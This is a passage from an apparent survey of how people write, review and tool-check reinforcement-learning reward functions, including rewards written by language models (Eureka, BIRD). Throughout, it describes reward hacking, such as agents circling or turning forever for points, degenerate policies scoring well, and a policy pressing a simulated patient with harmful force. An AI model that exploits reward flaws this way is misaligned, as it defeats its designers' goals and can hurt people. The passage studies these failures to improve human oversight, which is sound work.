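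To see how much the settings matter, they took 5,196 different rewards for Hungry Thirsty and trained ten agents on each, using Q-learning, a simple algorithm that learns the value of each action. They ranked the rewards by how long the agents stayed fed during training. Then they changed one setting, trained new agents and ranked the rewards again. They compared the rankings with Kendall's tau (τ), which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. Ignoring ties, the probability that both rankings put two randomly chosen rewards in the same order is (1 + τ)/2.

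| Setting changed | Tau | Agreement on a random pair |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factor, 0.99 or 0.8 | 0.07 | 54% |
| Discount factor, 0.99 or 0.5 | 0.04 | 52% |
| Discount factor, 0.8 or 0.5 | 0.12 | 56% |
| Learning rate, 0.25 or 0.05 | 0.11 | 56% |

The learning rate controls how much each new experience changes the agent's estimates, and it is unrelated to what the designer wants. Yet someone who knows which of two rewards works better at one learning rate can predict which works better at the other only slightly more accurately than by tossing a coin.

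The result was similar when they changed the algorithm, using 107 participant-written rewards that were valid in the easy layouts. Across six pairs of algorithms, tau ranged from −0.08 to 0.25. One reward kept the agent fed for an average of 46 steps per episode with one algorithm and for almost none with another. They had picked that reward because the gap was so large, and in 30 further runs it narrowed to about 28 steps versus 3. For PPO and A2C, the two algorithms whose rankings agreed most, the best reward was the plain task metric.

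Some of the disagreement is probably noise, because ten runs per reward may not be enough to rank thousands of rewards reliably. Ranking the same rewards twice with identical settings would show how much of it is noise. Changing the discount factor also changes the problem. At 0.5, food nine steps away counts for only 0.2% of its value, so the agent has little reason to walk there. But neither point makes a single training run more informative for a reviewer.

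Booth and colleagues also looked for overfitting among the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in the easy layouts. They retrained agents on each person's rewards with three standard algorithms. For 15 of the 22 (68%), at least one discarded reward beat the submitted one by a set margin with at least one of the algorithms. With one algorithm, the agent trained on a reward that participant P20 had discarded stayed fed for about 28 steps per episode, compared with about 0.2 for the agent trained on the submitted reward.

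This figure is weaker evidence than the 53%. The margin is only four steps in a 200-step episode, and with several discarded rewards and three algorithms, there were many chances to exceed it. The test also did not account for the algorithm and settings each participant had chosen. It shows that many people discarded a reward that would have worked better elsewhere, but not that the submitted reward was better in their own set-up.

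A reviewer who sees one badly behaved agent therefore can't conclude that the reward is wrong, since the same reward might work with a different learning rate. If the designer edits the reward until that agent improves, they may end up with a worse reward that happens to suit the algorithm. One well-behaved agent is also weak evidence that the reward is right. In Hungry Thirsty, each training run placed the food and water at random, and eight of the 12 layouts put them in adjacent corners. A single test of P23's reward would have had a two-in-three chance of using a layout in which the reward was valid.

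Knox and colleagues' preference check is more informative. If standing at the water scores higher than fetching food, the reward function is wrong. If it scores lower but the agent still stands there, the problem is in the training. The reviewer should run this check on the hardest layout as well as a typical one.

Like Knox and colleagues, Booth and colleagues recommend keeping the reward that specifies the task separate from the version that helps the algorithm learn. Designers can then adjust the learning reward and still judge every agent by the task reward.

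### Predicting what a reward will do

*Goals vs. Rewards* (Rani, Booth and Sreedharan, 2025) found that people read reward functions well, at least for very simple tasks, even though they write them badly. The study tested people recruited online, most of whom had never taken a course in artificial intelligence, on three small simulated worlds. In one, a robot moved a suitcase around a workspace. In another, an arm stacked blocks, and in the third, a battery-powered car picked up a passenger. Each world had six or seven facts, such as "the robot is holding the suitcase", and four or five actions. A reward function was a table of scores for taking a given action while a given fact was true.

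Fifteen people saw a finished reward table for each world and chose which of three videos showed the behaviour it would produce. They were right in 41 of 45 cases, or 91%. Another 15 people watched a video and filled in a table meant to produce the same behaviour, and 53% of their tables were wrong. The researchers checked each table by computing its best policy, much as Booth and colleagues had done.

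Rani and colleagues also asked the same people to work with goals, which are lists of facts that should be true at the end. They ran two follow-up studies of writing. One used videos that highlighted when a fact stopped being true. The other used only the suitcase world and let people score facts without mentioning actions.

| Study | Answers per method | Wrong goals | Wrong rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
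| Writing, main study | 45 | 82% | 53% |
| Writing, clearer videos | 15 | 27% | 33% |
| Writing, facts only | 15 | 33% | 33% |
| Predicting | 45 | 7% | 9% |

The most common mistake with goals was to include a condition that was true only partway through, such as holding a suitcase that the robot later put down. Clearer videos mostly fixed this. The share of wrong rewards was also lower in both follow-ups, but each had only 15 answers, so the difference could be due to chance. Either way, the error rate for writing seems to depend a good deal on the interface and instructions.

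The share of wrong rewards was 53% both here and in Hungry Thirsty, but this is a coincidence and doesn't mean that lay people write rewards as well as experts. Rani and colleagues' participants only had to reproduce one behaviour they had just watched, while Booth and colleagues' participants needed a reward that worked in 12 layouts with random thirst.

The gap between writing and predicting is large, but the 91% is weak evidence of how well someone would review a real reward function. Guessing accounts for some of the 91%, since a person choosing blindly among three videos would be right a third of the time. If everyone either knew the answer or guessed blindly, about 87% knew it, which is still high.

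The format also removes the hardest part of reviewing a reward function, which is thinking of the behaviour it will produce. One of the three videos always showed the right behaviour, so participants only had to recognise it. If people were shown the CoastRunners scoring rule and three videos, one of a boat circling in a lagoon while its score climbs, many would pick that one. But the designers had no such video when they chose the score, and a reviewer wouldn't have one either.

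The tasks were also deterministic (each action always had the same result), and the agents couldn't get stuck in loops. Rani and colleagues acknowledge both limits and call their findings preliminary. The tasks therefore lacked much of what made Hungry Thirsty difficult. P25's reward function fails because it gives a small reward at every step and because thirst makes the trip to the food risky. This study, which had neither repetition nor chance, can't show whether people would notice such a fault. The participants also read only correct reward functions, so they had no faults to find.

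### Finding faults

Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, gave 62 people a task closer to a reviewer's job. Participants read rules, written in a formal logic, that limited how the blue team could move in a grid-based game of capture the flag. They had to decide whether every plan that obeyed the rules would win and, if not, whether the rules allowed a losing plan or ruled out every plan. The rules were not rewards, but the task resembles reviewing a reward function because a single bad plan that fits the rules makes them faulty.

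Participants answered 45% of the questions correctly on average. Half of the rule sets were valid, so a person who answered "valid" every time would have scored about 50%. Participants were usually right about valid rule sets, but they were wrong more often than right about rule sets that allowed a losing plan. Siu and colleagues suggest that participants may have looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it.

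Translating the symbols into English made no significant difference. Participants who knew formal methods did somewhat better, but the 13 most familiar with them were just as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. *Little Tricky Logic* (2022), an earlier study of people who already knew a related logic, compares reading a specification to code review. When Siu and colleagues reanalysed its data, they found a similar bias towards approval.

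The same habit would lead a reviewer to approve P25's reward. The reviewer pictures the agent eating and sees that this earns 1 point per step, the highest number in the table. Mechergui and Sreedharan point out that people judge a reward only by the behaviours they believe it could produce, and this reviewer never thinks of the agent standing at the water. Reviewers would do better to ask what undesirable behaviour could earn more than the intended one.

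No published experiment appears to measure how many faults reviewers find in reward functions, or to compare reviewed rewards with unreviewed ones, although a more thorough search might find one. In 2021, *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* noted that there was no comprehensive way to assess how well people understand rewards. Other studies measure people's preferences. In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025), practitioners chose between rewards with different kinds of help. Having only the reward function was the least-liked option for 64% of them, but that doesn't show how often they chose wrongly.

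The nearest measured detection rate comes from *Toward Debugging Deep Reinforcement Learning Programs with RLExplorer* (Bouchoucha, Haj Yahmed and colleagues, 2024). The researchers planted five faults in a short program that trains an agent to balance a pole, and gave it to 15 people with up to five years' experience in deep reinforcement learning. The researchers marked where the faults were, so participants only had to work out what was wrong. In 15 minutes, participants diagnosed an average of 0.87 faults, or 17% of the five, and six people diagnosed none.

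None of the five faults was in the reward function. Reward functions could well be easier to review, because they are usually much shorter than training programs. Reviewers might also do better with more than 15 minutes. But real reviewers don't have the faulty line marked for them.

A proper test would take fairly little effort. Researchers could take working rewards for simulated tasks, plant a known fault in half of them, and ask engineers which ones they would approve. They would need to count false alarms too, because a reviewer who rejects everything finds every fault. They could then give the checks from Knox and colleagues to some of the engineers and see whether those engineers did better.

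Until someone runs such a test, it's hard to say how reliable a reviewer's approval is. Suppose 53 of 100 reward functions are faulty, as in Hungry Thirsty, and a reviewer catches half of the faulty ones (an invented figure) and approves all the sound ones. The reviewer then approves about 74, of which 36% are faulty. A second reviewer who catches half of the remaining faulty ones would lower this to 22%, but only if the two reviewers tend to miss different things.

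## Tools that help a person review a reward function

The hardest part of reviewing a reward function is anticipating the behaviour it will produce. Several research groups have built tools that show the reviewer concrete examples to judge, such as recorded behaviour or a new situation in which the reward may fail. These tools make reviewing easier, but the result depends heavily on which examples the reviewer sees.

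### Scoring the agreement between two rankings

The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient extends Knox and colleagues' preference check from a pass or fail to a score. A person ranks several trajectories (recordings of what an agent did) from best to worst. A program ranks the same trajectories by their return under the reward function, then compares the two rankings pair by pair. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* defines the coefficient with a version of Kendall's tau that allows for ties:

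$$\sigma = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P + Q + X_0)(P + Q + Y_0)}}$$

P is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, and Q is the number they put in opposite orders. X₀ is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y₀ is the number tied only in the person's ranking. As with ordinary tau, the result ranges from −1 to 1.

Knox's driving example gives four items to rank: a car that arrives, a parked car, a car that crashes, and the risky driver who crashes on one trip in ten. Their returns are in brackets below. (The coefficient can compare averages over many trajectories as well as single ones.)

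| Rank | Person | Reward function |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Arrives | Arrives (10) |
| 2 | Stays parked | Risky driver (4) |
| 3 | Risky driver | Stays parked (0) |
| 4 | Crashes | Crashes (−50) |

Four items make six pairs. The rankings agree on five and disagree on whether parking is better than risky driving, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. If the designer changes the crash score to −90, the risky driver's average falls to 0 and ties with parking. Then P is 5, Q is 0 and X₀ is 1, which gives 5/√30, or about 0.91. With any larger penalty, the coefficient is 1. But the coefficient stays at 0.67 for crash scores from −50 to −89, so a designer can't tell from it how close an edit has come to fixing the order.

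Potential-based hints don't change the coefficient as long as the trajectories in each pair have the same starting conditions, because the hints then shift both returns by the same amount. The proof assumes that episodes never end. If a recording stops after 200 steps with γ = 0.99, about 13% of the final state's potential remains in the return, which could reverse a close comparison.

### Choosing between two rewards

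The researchers tested the coefficient with 11 reinforcement-learning practitioners, using the Hungry Thirsty task. They told participants that a domain expert had ranked 12 trajectories, and showed them the ranking with video clips. Participants chose which of two reward functions better matched the expert's preferences, making four choices with each of three kinds of help. The better reward function was the one whose trained agents stayed fed for longer, averaged over three learning algorithms and a range of settings.

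| Information provided | Chose the better reward | Perceived workload (1 to 7) | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward functions only | 65% | 3.19 | 11.0 minutes |
| Plus the coefficient | 93% | 1.96 | 5.6 minutes |
| Plus the coefficient and a plot of both rankings | 95% | 1.83 | 6.6 minutes |

The differences in accuracy and workload from the first condition were statistically significant, but the differences in time were not. The 65% is also a rare measurement of how well practitioners judge reward functions by reading them. Guessing would have given 50%. Without the coefficient, more than half of the participants did no better than chance, although three made no mistakes. One participant wrote that it was "very hard to just look at the reward function and guess what will happen".

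The test favored the coefficient because the researchers generated the ranking from the task metric instead of asking an expert, and they used the same metric to decide which reward was better. A participant could probably have done well by always picking the reward with the higher score. A real expert would make mistakes and need time to rank the trajectories, and the times in the table don't include that work.

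Twelve trajectories may be enough for a rough score. Across 54 reward functions, scores from 12 trajectories had a rank correlation of 0.83 with scores from 1,200, so the two sets of scores put two randomly chosen reward functions in the same order about 91% of the time. With 25 trajectories, the correlation rose to 0.93.

But all of these trajectories came from a single layout, with food and water in adjacent corners. P23's reward from Booth and colleagues' study fails only when food and water are in opposite corners, so a good score here would be weak evidence that a reward lacks that fault. The researchers fixed the layout so that shaping wouldn't affect the scores. Since their proof only requires the two trajectories in each pair to share a start, a reviewer could instead rank the trajectories from each layout separately and pool the pairs.

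### Tuning eight weights by hand

Writing a reward is harder than choosing between two finished ones. In January 2026, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* reported a test in which 11 practitioners set the eight reward weights for Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft that must land between two flags. This time, one of the researchers had compared 148 pairs of video clips. The practitioners watched 15 of the pairs and could edit their weights as often as they liked. After each edit, they all saw the return of both trajectories in each pair, and six of them also saw the coefficient.

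Agents trained on the final rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time in the group with the coefficient and 20% in the group without it. Participants with the coefficient also rated the workload lower, at 2.81 out of 7 compared with 4.07.

Success rates varied widely within each group. With the coefficient, the six rewards led to success rates of 100%, 100%, 99%, 60%, 17% and 0%. Without it, one reward led to 99% and the other four to 0%. The p-value for the difference was 0.042 on a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would roughly double it. Participants who had the coefficient also rated themselves slightly more experienced. The result is encouraging, but one or two different participants could have changed it a lot.

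A high coefficient did not guarantee a good policy either. Two participants wrote similar rewards, with 10 points for a safe landing and −10 for a crash. One of them also subtracted 0.1 points for every step with an engine on, and used slightly different weights for tilt and speed. The reward with the engine penalty had the higher coefficient, 0.68 compared with 0.62, but its agents never landed on the pad, while the other reward's agents always did. The penalty may explain the failure, because running the main engine for 200 steps would lose 20 points, which is the difference between landing safely and crashing. A reviewer could find this on paper by comparing the return of a long, careful landing with that of a quick crash.

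Another participant gave 1,000 points for a safe landing and nothing for anything else. This reward had a coefficient of 0.73, but agents trained with it reached the pad only 17% of the time. The reward is sparse, so it's hard to learn from, and it doesn't specify where to land.

Participants edited their weights 44 times on average with the coefficient and 50 times without it. Once someone has compared the trajectories, a computer can edit the weights instead. The researchers replaced the all-or-nothing count of agreements with a smooth approximation, so an ordinary training algorithm could adjust the weights. Rewards fitted to the 148 comparisons averaged 70% success, about the same as participants achieved with the coefficient, while Lunar Lander's built-in reward reached 100%.

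The fitted reward is still a weighted sum, so a person can read it. Fitting a reward to comparisons that favoured aggressive driving in the racing game Gran Turismo 7 reduced the collision penalty almost to zero. That may be acceptable in a game, but a reviewer would want to notice it before anyone used the same procedure on a real vehicle.

### Treating the written reward as evidence

A designer usually writes a reward with particular situations in mind. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) therefore treats the written reward as evidence about what the designer wants, interpreted in light of those situations. In the paper's example, a designer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. The designer expects only dirt and grass, so the reward leaves out lava. If the robot later comes across lava and follows the reward literally, it may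 drive through it.

Their model gives the probability that a designer who wants w\* will write w̃:

$$P(\tilde{w} \mid w^{*}, \tilde{M}) \propto \exp\left(\beta\, \mathbb{E}\left[w^{*\top}\phi(\xi) \,\middle|\, \xi \sim \pi(\xi \mid \tilde{w}, \tilde{M})\right]\right)$$

M̃ is the environment the designer had in mind, and ξ is a trajectory that a robot trained on w̃ would follow there. φ(ξ) lists the trajectory's features, such as how many squares of grass it crosses, and the weights w\* turn that list into a score. A higher β means a more reliable designer. The formula makes a written reward more likely if it leads to behaviour the designer would like in that environment. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible intention:

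$$P(w^{*} \mid \tilde{w}, \tilde{M}) \propto P(\tilde{w} \mid w^{*}, \tilde{M})\, P(w^{*})$$

In a small invented version of the lava example, the designer's map has two equally long routes to the target, one over five squares of dirt and the other over five squares of grass. The designer can put a penalty of 1 point a square on either grass or dirt, and chooses grass, which sends the robot along the dirt. Suppose β is 1 and there are four possible intentions, all equally likely at first.

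| What the designer might want | Score of dirt route | Score of grass route | Chance of writing the grass penalty | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid grass, and lava costs 10 a square | 0 | −5 | 99.3% | 33.3% |
| Avoid grass, and lava doesn't matter | 0 | −5 | 99.3% | 33.3% |
| Avoid grass, and lava earns 10 a square | 0 | −5 | 99.3% | 33.3% |
| Avoid dirt, and lava doesn't matter | −5 | 0 | 0.7% | 0.2% |

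The 99.3% is e⁰/(e⁰ + e⁻⁵). The written reward makes it very unlikely that the designer dislikes dirt, but it gives no information about lava because the map had none.

Now the robot reaches a site where the direct route crosses two squares of lava and a detour crosses three squares of grass. The written reward, taken literally, gives 0 for the lava route and −3 for the detour, so the robot drives into the lava. Averaging the lava route's scores under the three likely intentions doesn't change the choice, because −20, 0 and +20 also average 0. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot judge each route by its worst plausible score, which is −20 for the lava route and −3 for the detour, so the robot takes the detour.

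In their simulations, robots that planned this way entered lava less often than robots that followed the written reward literally, even when the robots had only raw sensor readings and no label for lava. Both kinds of robot did worse when a classifier first sorted every square into dirt, grass or target. The classifier sometimes labelled lava as a target, which misled the literal robots, and the sorting also made it harder to work out which intentions were plausible.

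Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that this caution would also make the robot avoid good surprises, such as a pot of gold. Their method requires the designer's real intention to be among the candidates, and they tested it only with simulated designers.

A more serious problem is that the method assumes the written reward works well in the environment the designer had in mind. More than half of the rewards in Booth and colleagues' study failed to encode the task. Given P25's reward, the method would tend to infer that P25 wanted the agent to stand at the water and drink. It can handle situations the designer forgot, but it helps much less when the designer has added up the rewards wrongly.

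### Showing designers where their reward may fail

The robot in this example avoids the lava without anyone learning that the reward was incomplete. He and Dragan (2021), in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, use the same model to tell the designer while there is still time to change the reward:

1. The designer writes a reward that works in one or more starting environments.
2. The program estimates how likely each possible intention is, as in the table above.
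3. It samples new environments and calculates how much it would expect to learn from the designer's answer in each.
4. It shows the designer the most informative environment and what the robot would do there.
5. The designer revises the reward, and the process repeats.

Information theory measures uncertainty as entropy, and the program looks for the environment M that should reduce it most:

$$f(M) = H[w \mid \text{answers so far}] - \mathbb{E}\bigl[H[w \mid \text{answers so far and the answer in } M]\bigr]$$

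With three equally likely views about lava, the entropy is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. Another map without lava would not reduce it. On the map with the lava shortcut, a designer who thinks lava should be penalized would revise the reward so that the robot takes the detour, while a designer with either other view would keep the direct route. A revision, which has a probability of one in three, would leave no uncertainty, and keeping the direct route would leave 1 bit. The expected remaining entropy is therefore 0.67 bits, so the map would remove about 0.92 bits on average. The program would show the designer this map, although it has no information about whether lava is dangerous.

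He and Dragan tested the method on a simulated car that had to merge into the left lane among two other cars and two traffic cones. The reward was a weighted sum of six features, including progress and distance from other vehicles. With simulated designers, the method improved the reward faster than showing them random environments or the most crowded ones. Some of the useful environments looked easy, including one where the car crashed on a fairly empty road.

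They then recruited 14 robotics experts from their own institution. After ten minutes of practice, the experts revised rewards over four rounds with each way of choosing environments. He and Dragan counted seven kinds of violation on new roads, such as collisions, speeding and leaving the track. Rewards designed with the informative environments led to the fewest violations on average, but the paper reports no significance test for this result. The experts also rated the car's behaviour in those environments as worse than in the crowded ones, which suggests that the method was finding real weaknesses. Some of the failures they rated worst, such as narrowly missing another car, were not among the seven kinds of violation, so a reviewer with only an automatic checklist would have missed them.

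The method needs a simulator and a fast way to work out what the robot would do. For each proposal, it compares 500 possible rewards in 64 environments, or 32,000 planning problems. The computer solved these in about four minutes because planning a short drive is quick. If every problem needed an hour of reinforcement learning, one proposal would take more than three and a half years on the same computer. He and Dragan acknowledge that simply putting reinforcement learning inside this loop is impractical.

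### Marking bad behaviour during training

ITERS, from *Iterative Reward Shaping using Human Feedback for Correcting Reward Misspecification* (Gajcin, McCarthy and colleagues, 2023), works with reinforcement learning because it examines one agent at a time. Training pauses at regular intervals so the user can watch the agent's ten highest-scoring episodes under the current reward. These episodes are a sensible place to look for reward hacking, since an agent that has found a way to exploit the reward will score highly by using it.

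The user marks a stretch of bad behaviour and explains what is wrong with it by naming a feature, naming the actions or writing a simple rule. For example, the user might mark a car that keeps changing lanes and name its sideways position as the reason. The program then makes 10,000 variations that keep the important part and randomise the rest. A neural network learns from these to predict how often the user would mark a given stretch, and its prediction becomes a penalty in the next round of training:

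$$r_t = R_{\text{env}}(s_t, a_t) - \lambda R_s(\text{recent states and actions})$$

R_env is the original reward, R_s is the network's prediction and λ sets the strength of the penalty. (The paper prints a plus sign before λ. With the positive values it uses, this would reward the agent for whatever the user marked, but the text describes the term as a penalty.)

All the feedback in the experiments came from simulated users, programs that marked behaviour according to fixed rules.

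| Task | What the reward left out | What the simulated user marked | Average number of marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal in a small grid | A cost for turning | Four turns in a row | 3 |
| Drive on a motorway | A cost for changing lanes | More than two lane changes in five steps | 123 |
| Manage a shop's stock | The cost of deliveries | More than five orders in a week | 4 |

With the best λ for each task, the agents behaved about as well as agents trained on the correct reward. The researchers tried several values of λ by hand, and some were too weak to fix the problem within the 30 to 50 rounds allowed. The simulated users were also set up to look for the exact fault and marked it consistently. A person might not notice the lane changes, or might mark them in one round and ignore them in the next. Gajcin and colleagues leave a study with real users to future work.

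The grid task didn't need the tool. Its reward gave 1 point for reaching the goal and took away 1 for each step forward, while turning was free. An agent three steps from the goal therefore loses more points getting there than it gains by arriving, and it scores higher by turning on the spot forever. A reviewer could work this out on paper in a minute, whereas the experiment ran for 50 rounds of 20,000 training steps. ITERS also leaves the faulty formula in place and adds a neural network to it, so the corrected reward is harder to read than the original.

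### What each tool asks for and what it can miss

| Tool | What the person does | What else it needs | A fault it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory Alignment Coefficient | Ranks about a dozen trajectories, or compares pairs | Varied recordings | A loophole that none of the recordings shows |
| Inverse reward design | Writes a reward and specifies the environments it was for | Candidate rewards and a planner | A reward that already fails in those environments |
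| Assisted reward design | Revises the reward for each new environment | A simulator and a fast planner | A danger that the simulator leaves out |
| ITERS | Watches episodes, marks bad stretches and explains them | Repeated training | A loophole that the agent hasn't found yet |

The coefficient takes the least work and requires no training, but it depends on which recordings the reviewer chooses. Suppose a reviewer ranks 12 CoastRunners races in which every boat follows the course, and the game's scores give the same order. The coefficient is 1, even though a boat circling in the lagoon would score higher. If the reviewer adds one recording of a circling boat and ranks it last, but it has the highest score, 12 of the 78 pairs disagree and the coefficient falls to 0.69.

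A larger collection can hide the same fault. With 99 ordinary races and one circling boat, the coefficient is 0.96. The coefficient weights every pair equally, but training pushes the agent towards whatever scores highest, so a mistake at the top of the ranking matters much more than one in the middle. A reviewer should therefore watch the highest-return trajectories, whatever the coefficient.

*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* suggests human demonstrations and cloned policies as possible sources of trajectories. Engineers who have already collected demonstrations can reuse them, but a competent operator is unlikely to show failures such as circling in a lagoon. The reviewer also needs recordings of failures, ideally including some from agents trained on the reward under review. ITERS supplies recordings of such agents automatically, although a short training run with a small network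 may miss a loophole that a longer run would expose.

A recording can capture a faulty behaviour without showing the fault. A video of a robot inserting a plug may look perfect while the socket is cracking behind the panel, and a reviewer would rank it above a slower, gentler attempt. Adding force readings to the video would help, but someone would first have to realise that force might matter.

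## Reviewing rewards written by language models and tests used as rewards

Language models can now write reward functions and revise them after each round of training. This automates the trial and error that most designers use, but it gives reviewers much more to check because one search can produce dozens of rewards for a single task.

### How the loop works

Most of these systems follow the pattern that Ma, Liang and colleagues set in *Eureka* (2023):

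1. A language model, in their case GPT-4, receives a description of the task and the parts of the simulator's code that define the state and the actions.
2. It writes 16 reward functions as short Python programs.
3. The system trains a policy on each program that runs, and scores the policy with a task metric that a person has supplied.
4. It keeps the reward whose policy scored highest, and gives GPT-4 a written summary of how each term in that reward changed during training.
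5. GPT-4 writes 16 new versions of the winner. The search stops after five rounds.

Ma and colleagues give an example in which a robot hand has to turn an object. As printed, the first version adds the distance between the object and the nearest fingertip to the reward, so the hand gets more reward when the object is further away. With distances in metres, this term is 0.05 at 5 centimetres and 0.10 at 10 centimetres. Without anyone pointing out the mistake, a later version replaces the distance *d* with e^(−10d), which is 0.61 and 0.37 at the same distances, so the hand now gets more reward for staying close.

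The loop can correct a fault like this if the fault lowers the task metric, but it can't correct a fault in the metric itself.

Ma and colleagues ran the search five times for each of 29 simulated tasks, which allowed up to 400 candidate rewards per task. The best ones matched or beat rewards written by the benchmarks' own researchers on 24 tasks. The abstract's claim that they outperform human experts on 83% of the tasks (24 of 29) apparently counts ties as wins. The search had the advantage of testing hundreds of candidates on the same metric used in the final comparison, but the training settings had been chosen to suit the human rewards.

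By October 2026, there were enough variants to need their own benchmark. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), from researchers at the University of Edinburgh and Anthropic, introduces one called BIRD. It represents 14 published methods in a single framework and compares six of them, with Claude Opus 5 writing all the rewards. A typical search trained 40 policies, eight in each of five rounds.

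The six methods performed surprisingly similarly, and only four of 30 design choices clearly helped. The researchers then added a few simple choices to an existing method to produce two new ones, which ranked first and second overall. The first selects rewards using a score supplied with the benchmark. The second replaces that score with ratings from a vision-language model, which can interpret images as well as text. The model rates how well the robot did the task based on 20 frames from each video.

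### Where a person can step in

| What to review | What to ask | What the reviewer can still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Task description | Does it cover everything that matters, including how the robot should do the task? | A requirement that nobody has thought of |
| Reward code | Are the signs and sizes right, and can the agent collect a hint repeatedly? | Behaviour that depends on how the simulator responds |
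| Score that selects the winners | Could a bad policy score well? | A bad policy that nobody has imagined |
| Rollouts | Did the robot do the task acceptably? | Forces, speeds and anything the camera doesn't show |

At ten minutes per reward, reading the code for 40 rewards would take nearly seven hours. Reading only the winning reward may be enough if the final policy trains on that reward alone. However, some methods start each new policy from the best one found so far. A policy can then keep behavior it learned from a reward that the search has since discarded, and the reviewer would need to read that reward as well.

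The code is usually easy to follow. Most of the rewards in BIRD are weighted sums, and later rounds mainly adjust the weights, so a reviewer who has read one version can focus on the changes in the next. But readable code can still produce a useless policy. In one round on a button-pressing task, the language model wrote eight rewards that all passed the automatic checks. The best led to a policy that succeeded 89% of the time, and the worst to one that never succeeded.

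Comparing a generated reward with an expert's doesn't help much. The BIRD paper measured the distance between each round's best reward and the benchmark's reference reward, which the language model never sees. On most tasks, the distance didn't shrink over the rounds, and rewards closer to the reference didn't lead to better policies. Ma and colleagues likewise found that most of their rewards correlated only weakly with the human ones, and that a few correlated negatively yet performed much better than the human ones. A reviewer therefore shouldn't reject a reward just for looking unfamiliar. Calculating the reward that good and bad episodes would receive is a better test.

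The same calculation applies to the score used to select the winning rewards, which acts as a reward for the search. Training pushes each policy towards its reward, and the search pushes the rewards towards the score. If the score leaves out an outcome or measures a stand-in for the goal, a better search will find more ways to exploit that flaw. One sound score can do more good than 40 careful readings of the code, because it affects every choice the search makes.

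A person can also replace the score with written comments. Ma and colleagues tried this on a simulated humanoid learning to run. After each round, someone described what was wrong with the movement and GPT-4 revised the reward. They showed 20 people two videos, one of this humanoid and one of a humanoid trained on the best reward from the automatic search. A large majority preferred the one trained with comments, although it ran a bit more slowly. Its gait was steadier, which the automatic search did not select for because it scored rewards by speed.

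Ma and colleagues also started some searches from a human-written reward and got better results than with either the human reward or the ordinary search alone. They suggest that people usually know which measurements matter but are less good at turning them into a reward. This fits the Hungry Thirsty results, where experts could rank the states sensibly but often didn't add up what each policy would earn. A person could therefore list the outcomes that matter and let a program tune the formula.

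### What two people saw in the videos

The BIRD researchers checked whether high scores meant good behaviour. Two of them watched 257 clips of trained policies and rated each on a five-point scale for completion (whether the robot did the task). For most clips, they also rated naturalness (whether the robot did the task the way they expected). They didn't know which method had produced each clip. The table compares their completion ratings with the benchmarks' own scores, both rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

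| Benchmark | Typical task | Clips | Average score | Average human rating | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World | A robot arm opens a drawer | 79 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Gym MuJoCo | A simple simulated body hops or swims | 41 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Assistax | A robot arm scratches a patient's itch | 70 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| HumanoidBench | A humanoid walks or crawls | 67 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.26 |

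The ratings and scores largely agree on Meta-World, where a viewer can see whether the drawer is open. The two low correlations seem to have different causes. On Assistax, the raters were more generous than the benchmark. The arm reached the patient and held a plausible pose, but the camera was often too far away to show whether the tool was touching the right spot. On HumanoidBench, the raters were much harsher, because the benchmark gave points for upright, forward-moving behaviour that the raters didn't consider walking.

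In the first case, the video misled the people, and in the second, the score was probably wrong. A reviewer couldn't tell which had happened from a low correlation alone. The Assistax figure is also very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.76.

Of the 67 learned policies on HumanoidBench, nine earned more than 75% of the reference reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. The researchers suspected that reinforcement learning might have found strange solutions to a sound reward, so they wrote two policies by hand. One hopped while facing backwards and the other rocked on the spot, and both earned about as much as the learned ones. This is strong evidence against the reward. A reviewer could run the same kind of test with little effort before any search begins, by scripting a few silly policies and checking their scores.

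The worst case came from Assistax. A policy for scratching an itch scored well on the reference reward, but at one point it pressed the simulated patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. The researchers note that this is enough to cause severe pain. As with the cracked socket, a reviewer would need force readings to notice this. The reference reward includes terms for contact force, so even a reviewer checking for missing outcomes might have approved the reward. To catch the problem, they would have had to calculate how much force a policy could apply and still score well.

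The vision-language model was a poor substitute for a person for rating the best policies. Its ratings differed from the benchmark's scores by about 0.42 on average when the scores were high, while the human ratings differed by about 0.23 at every score level. This is a serious weakness when the model is used to choose the best of several good candidates.

The model had also rated clips in which the camera angle hid the outcome. People noticed this when they looked at the clips, and the researchers rendered them again from better angles. They also found inaccurate task descriptions. An automatic loop is unlikely to find such a mistake, because a search can write sound code and train a good policy for the wrong description, and a judge given the same description can rate the result highly.

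The study is small, and both raters are authors of the paper, so they knew what it was about. On clips that both rated, their ratings had a correlation of 0.83 for completion but only 0.54 for naturalness. A strange movement also isn't necessarily a bad one. Still, 70 of the 73 naturalness ratings on HumanoidBench were the lowest possible, and other viewers are very unlikely to mistake a backwards hop for a walk.

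### A language model as the reviewer

Some systems use a language model to review the reward before training. *Auto MC-Reward* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) used three copies of GPT-4 to train an agent in Minecraft. The first, the designer, writes the reward code, with comments explaining its reasoning. The second, the critic, reviews the code. The third, the trajectory analyser, reads records of failed attempts and suggests changes.

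The critic checks four things:

- whether the code has errors in its syntax or data types;
- whether it does what the designer's comments say it should do;
- whether it follows the required format;
- whether it takes account of the information supplied about the game.

If the code fails, the designer revises it and submits it again, up to three times. The designer might, for example, write "magma" in a penalty for lava, a name the game doesn't use. The program would run without an error, but the penalty would never apply. A critic with the list of block names can catch this mistake, which a person could easily miss.

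The main test was to find diamond ore underground without dying in lava. The agent started from a policy that was cloned from recorded play and succeeded 38.9% of the time.

| What reviewed the designer's reward | Success rate |
|---|---|
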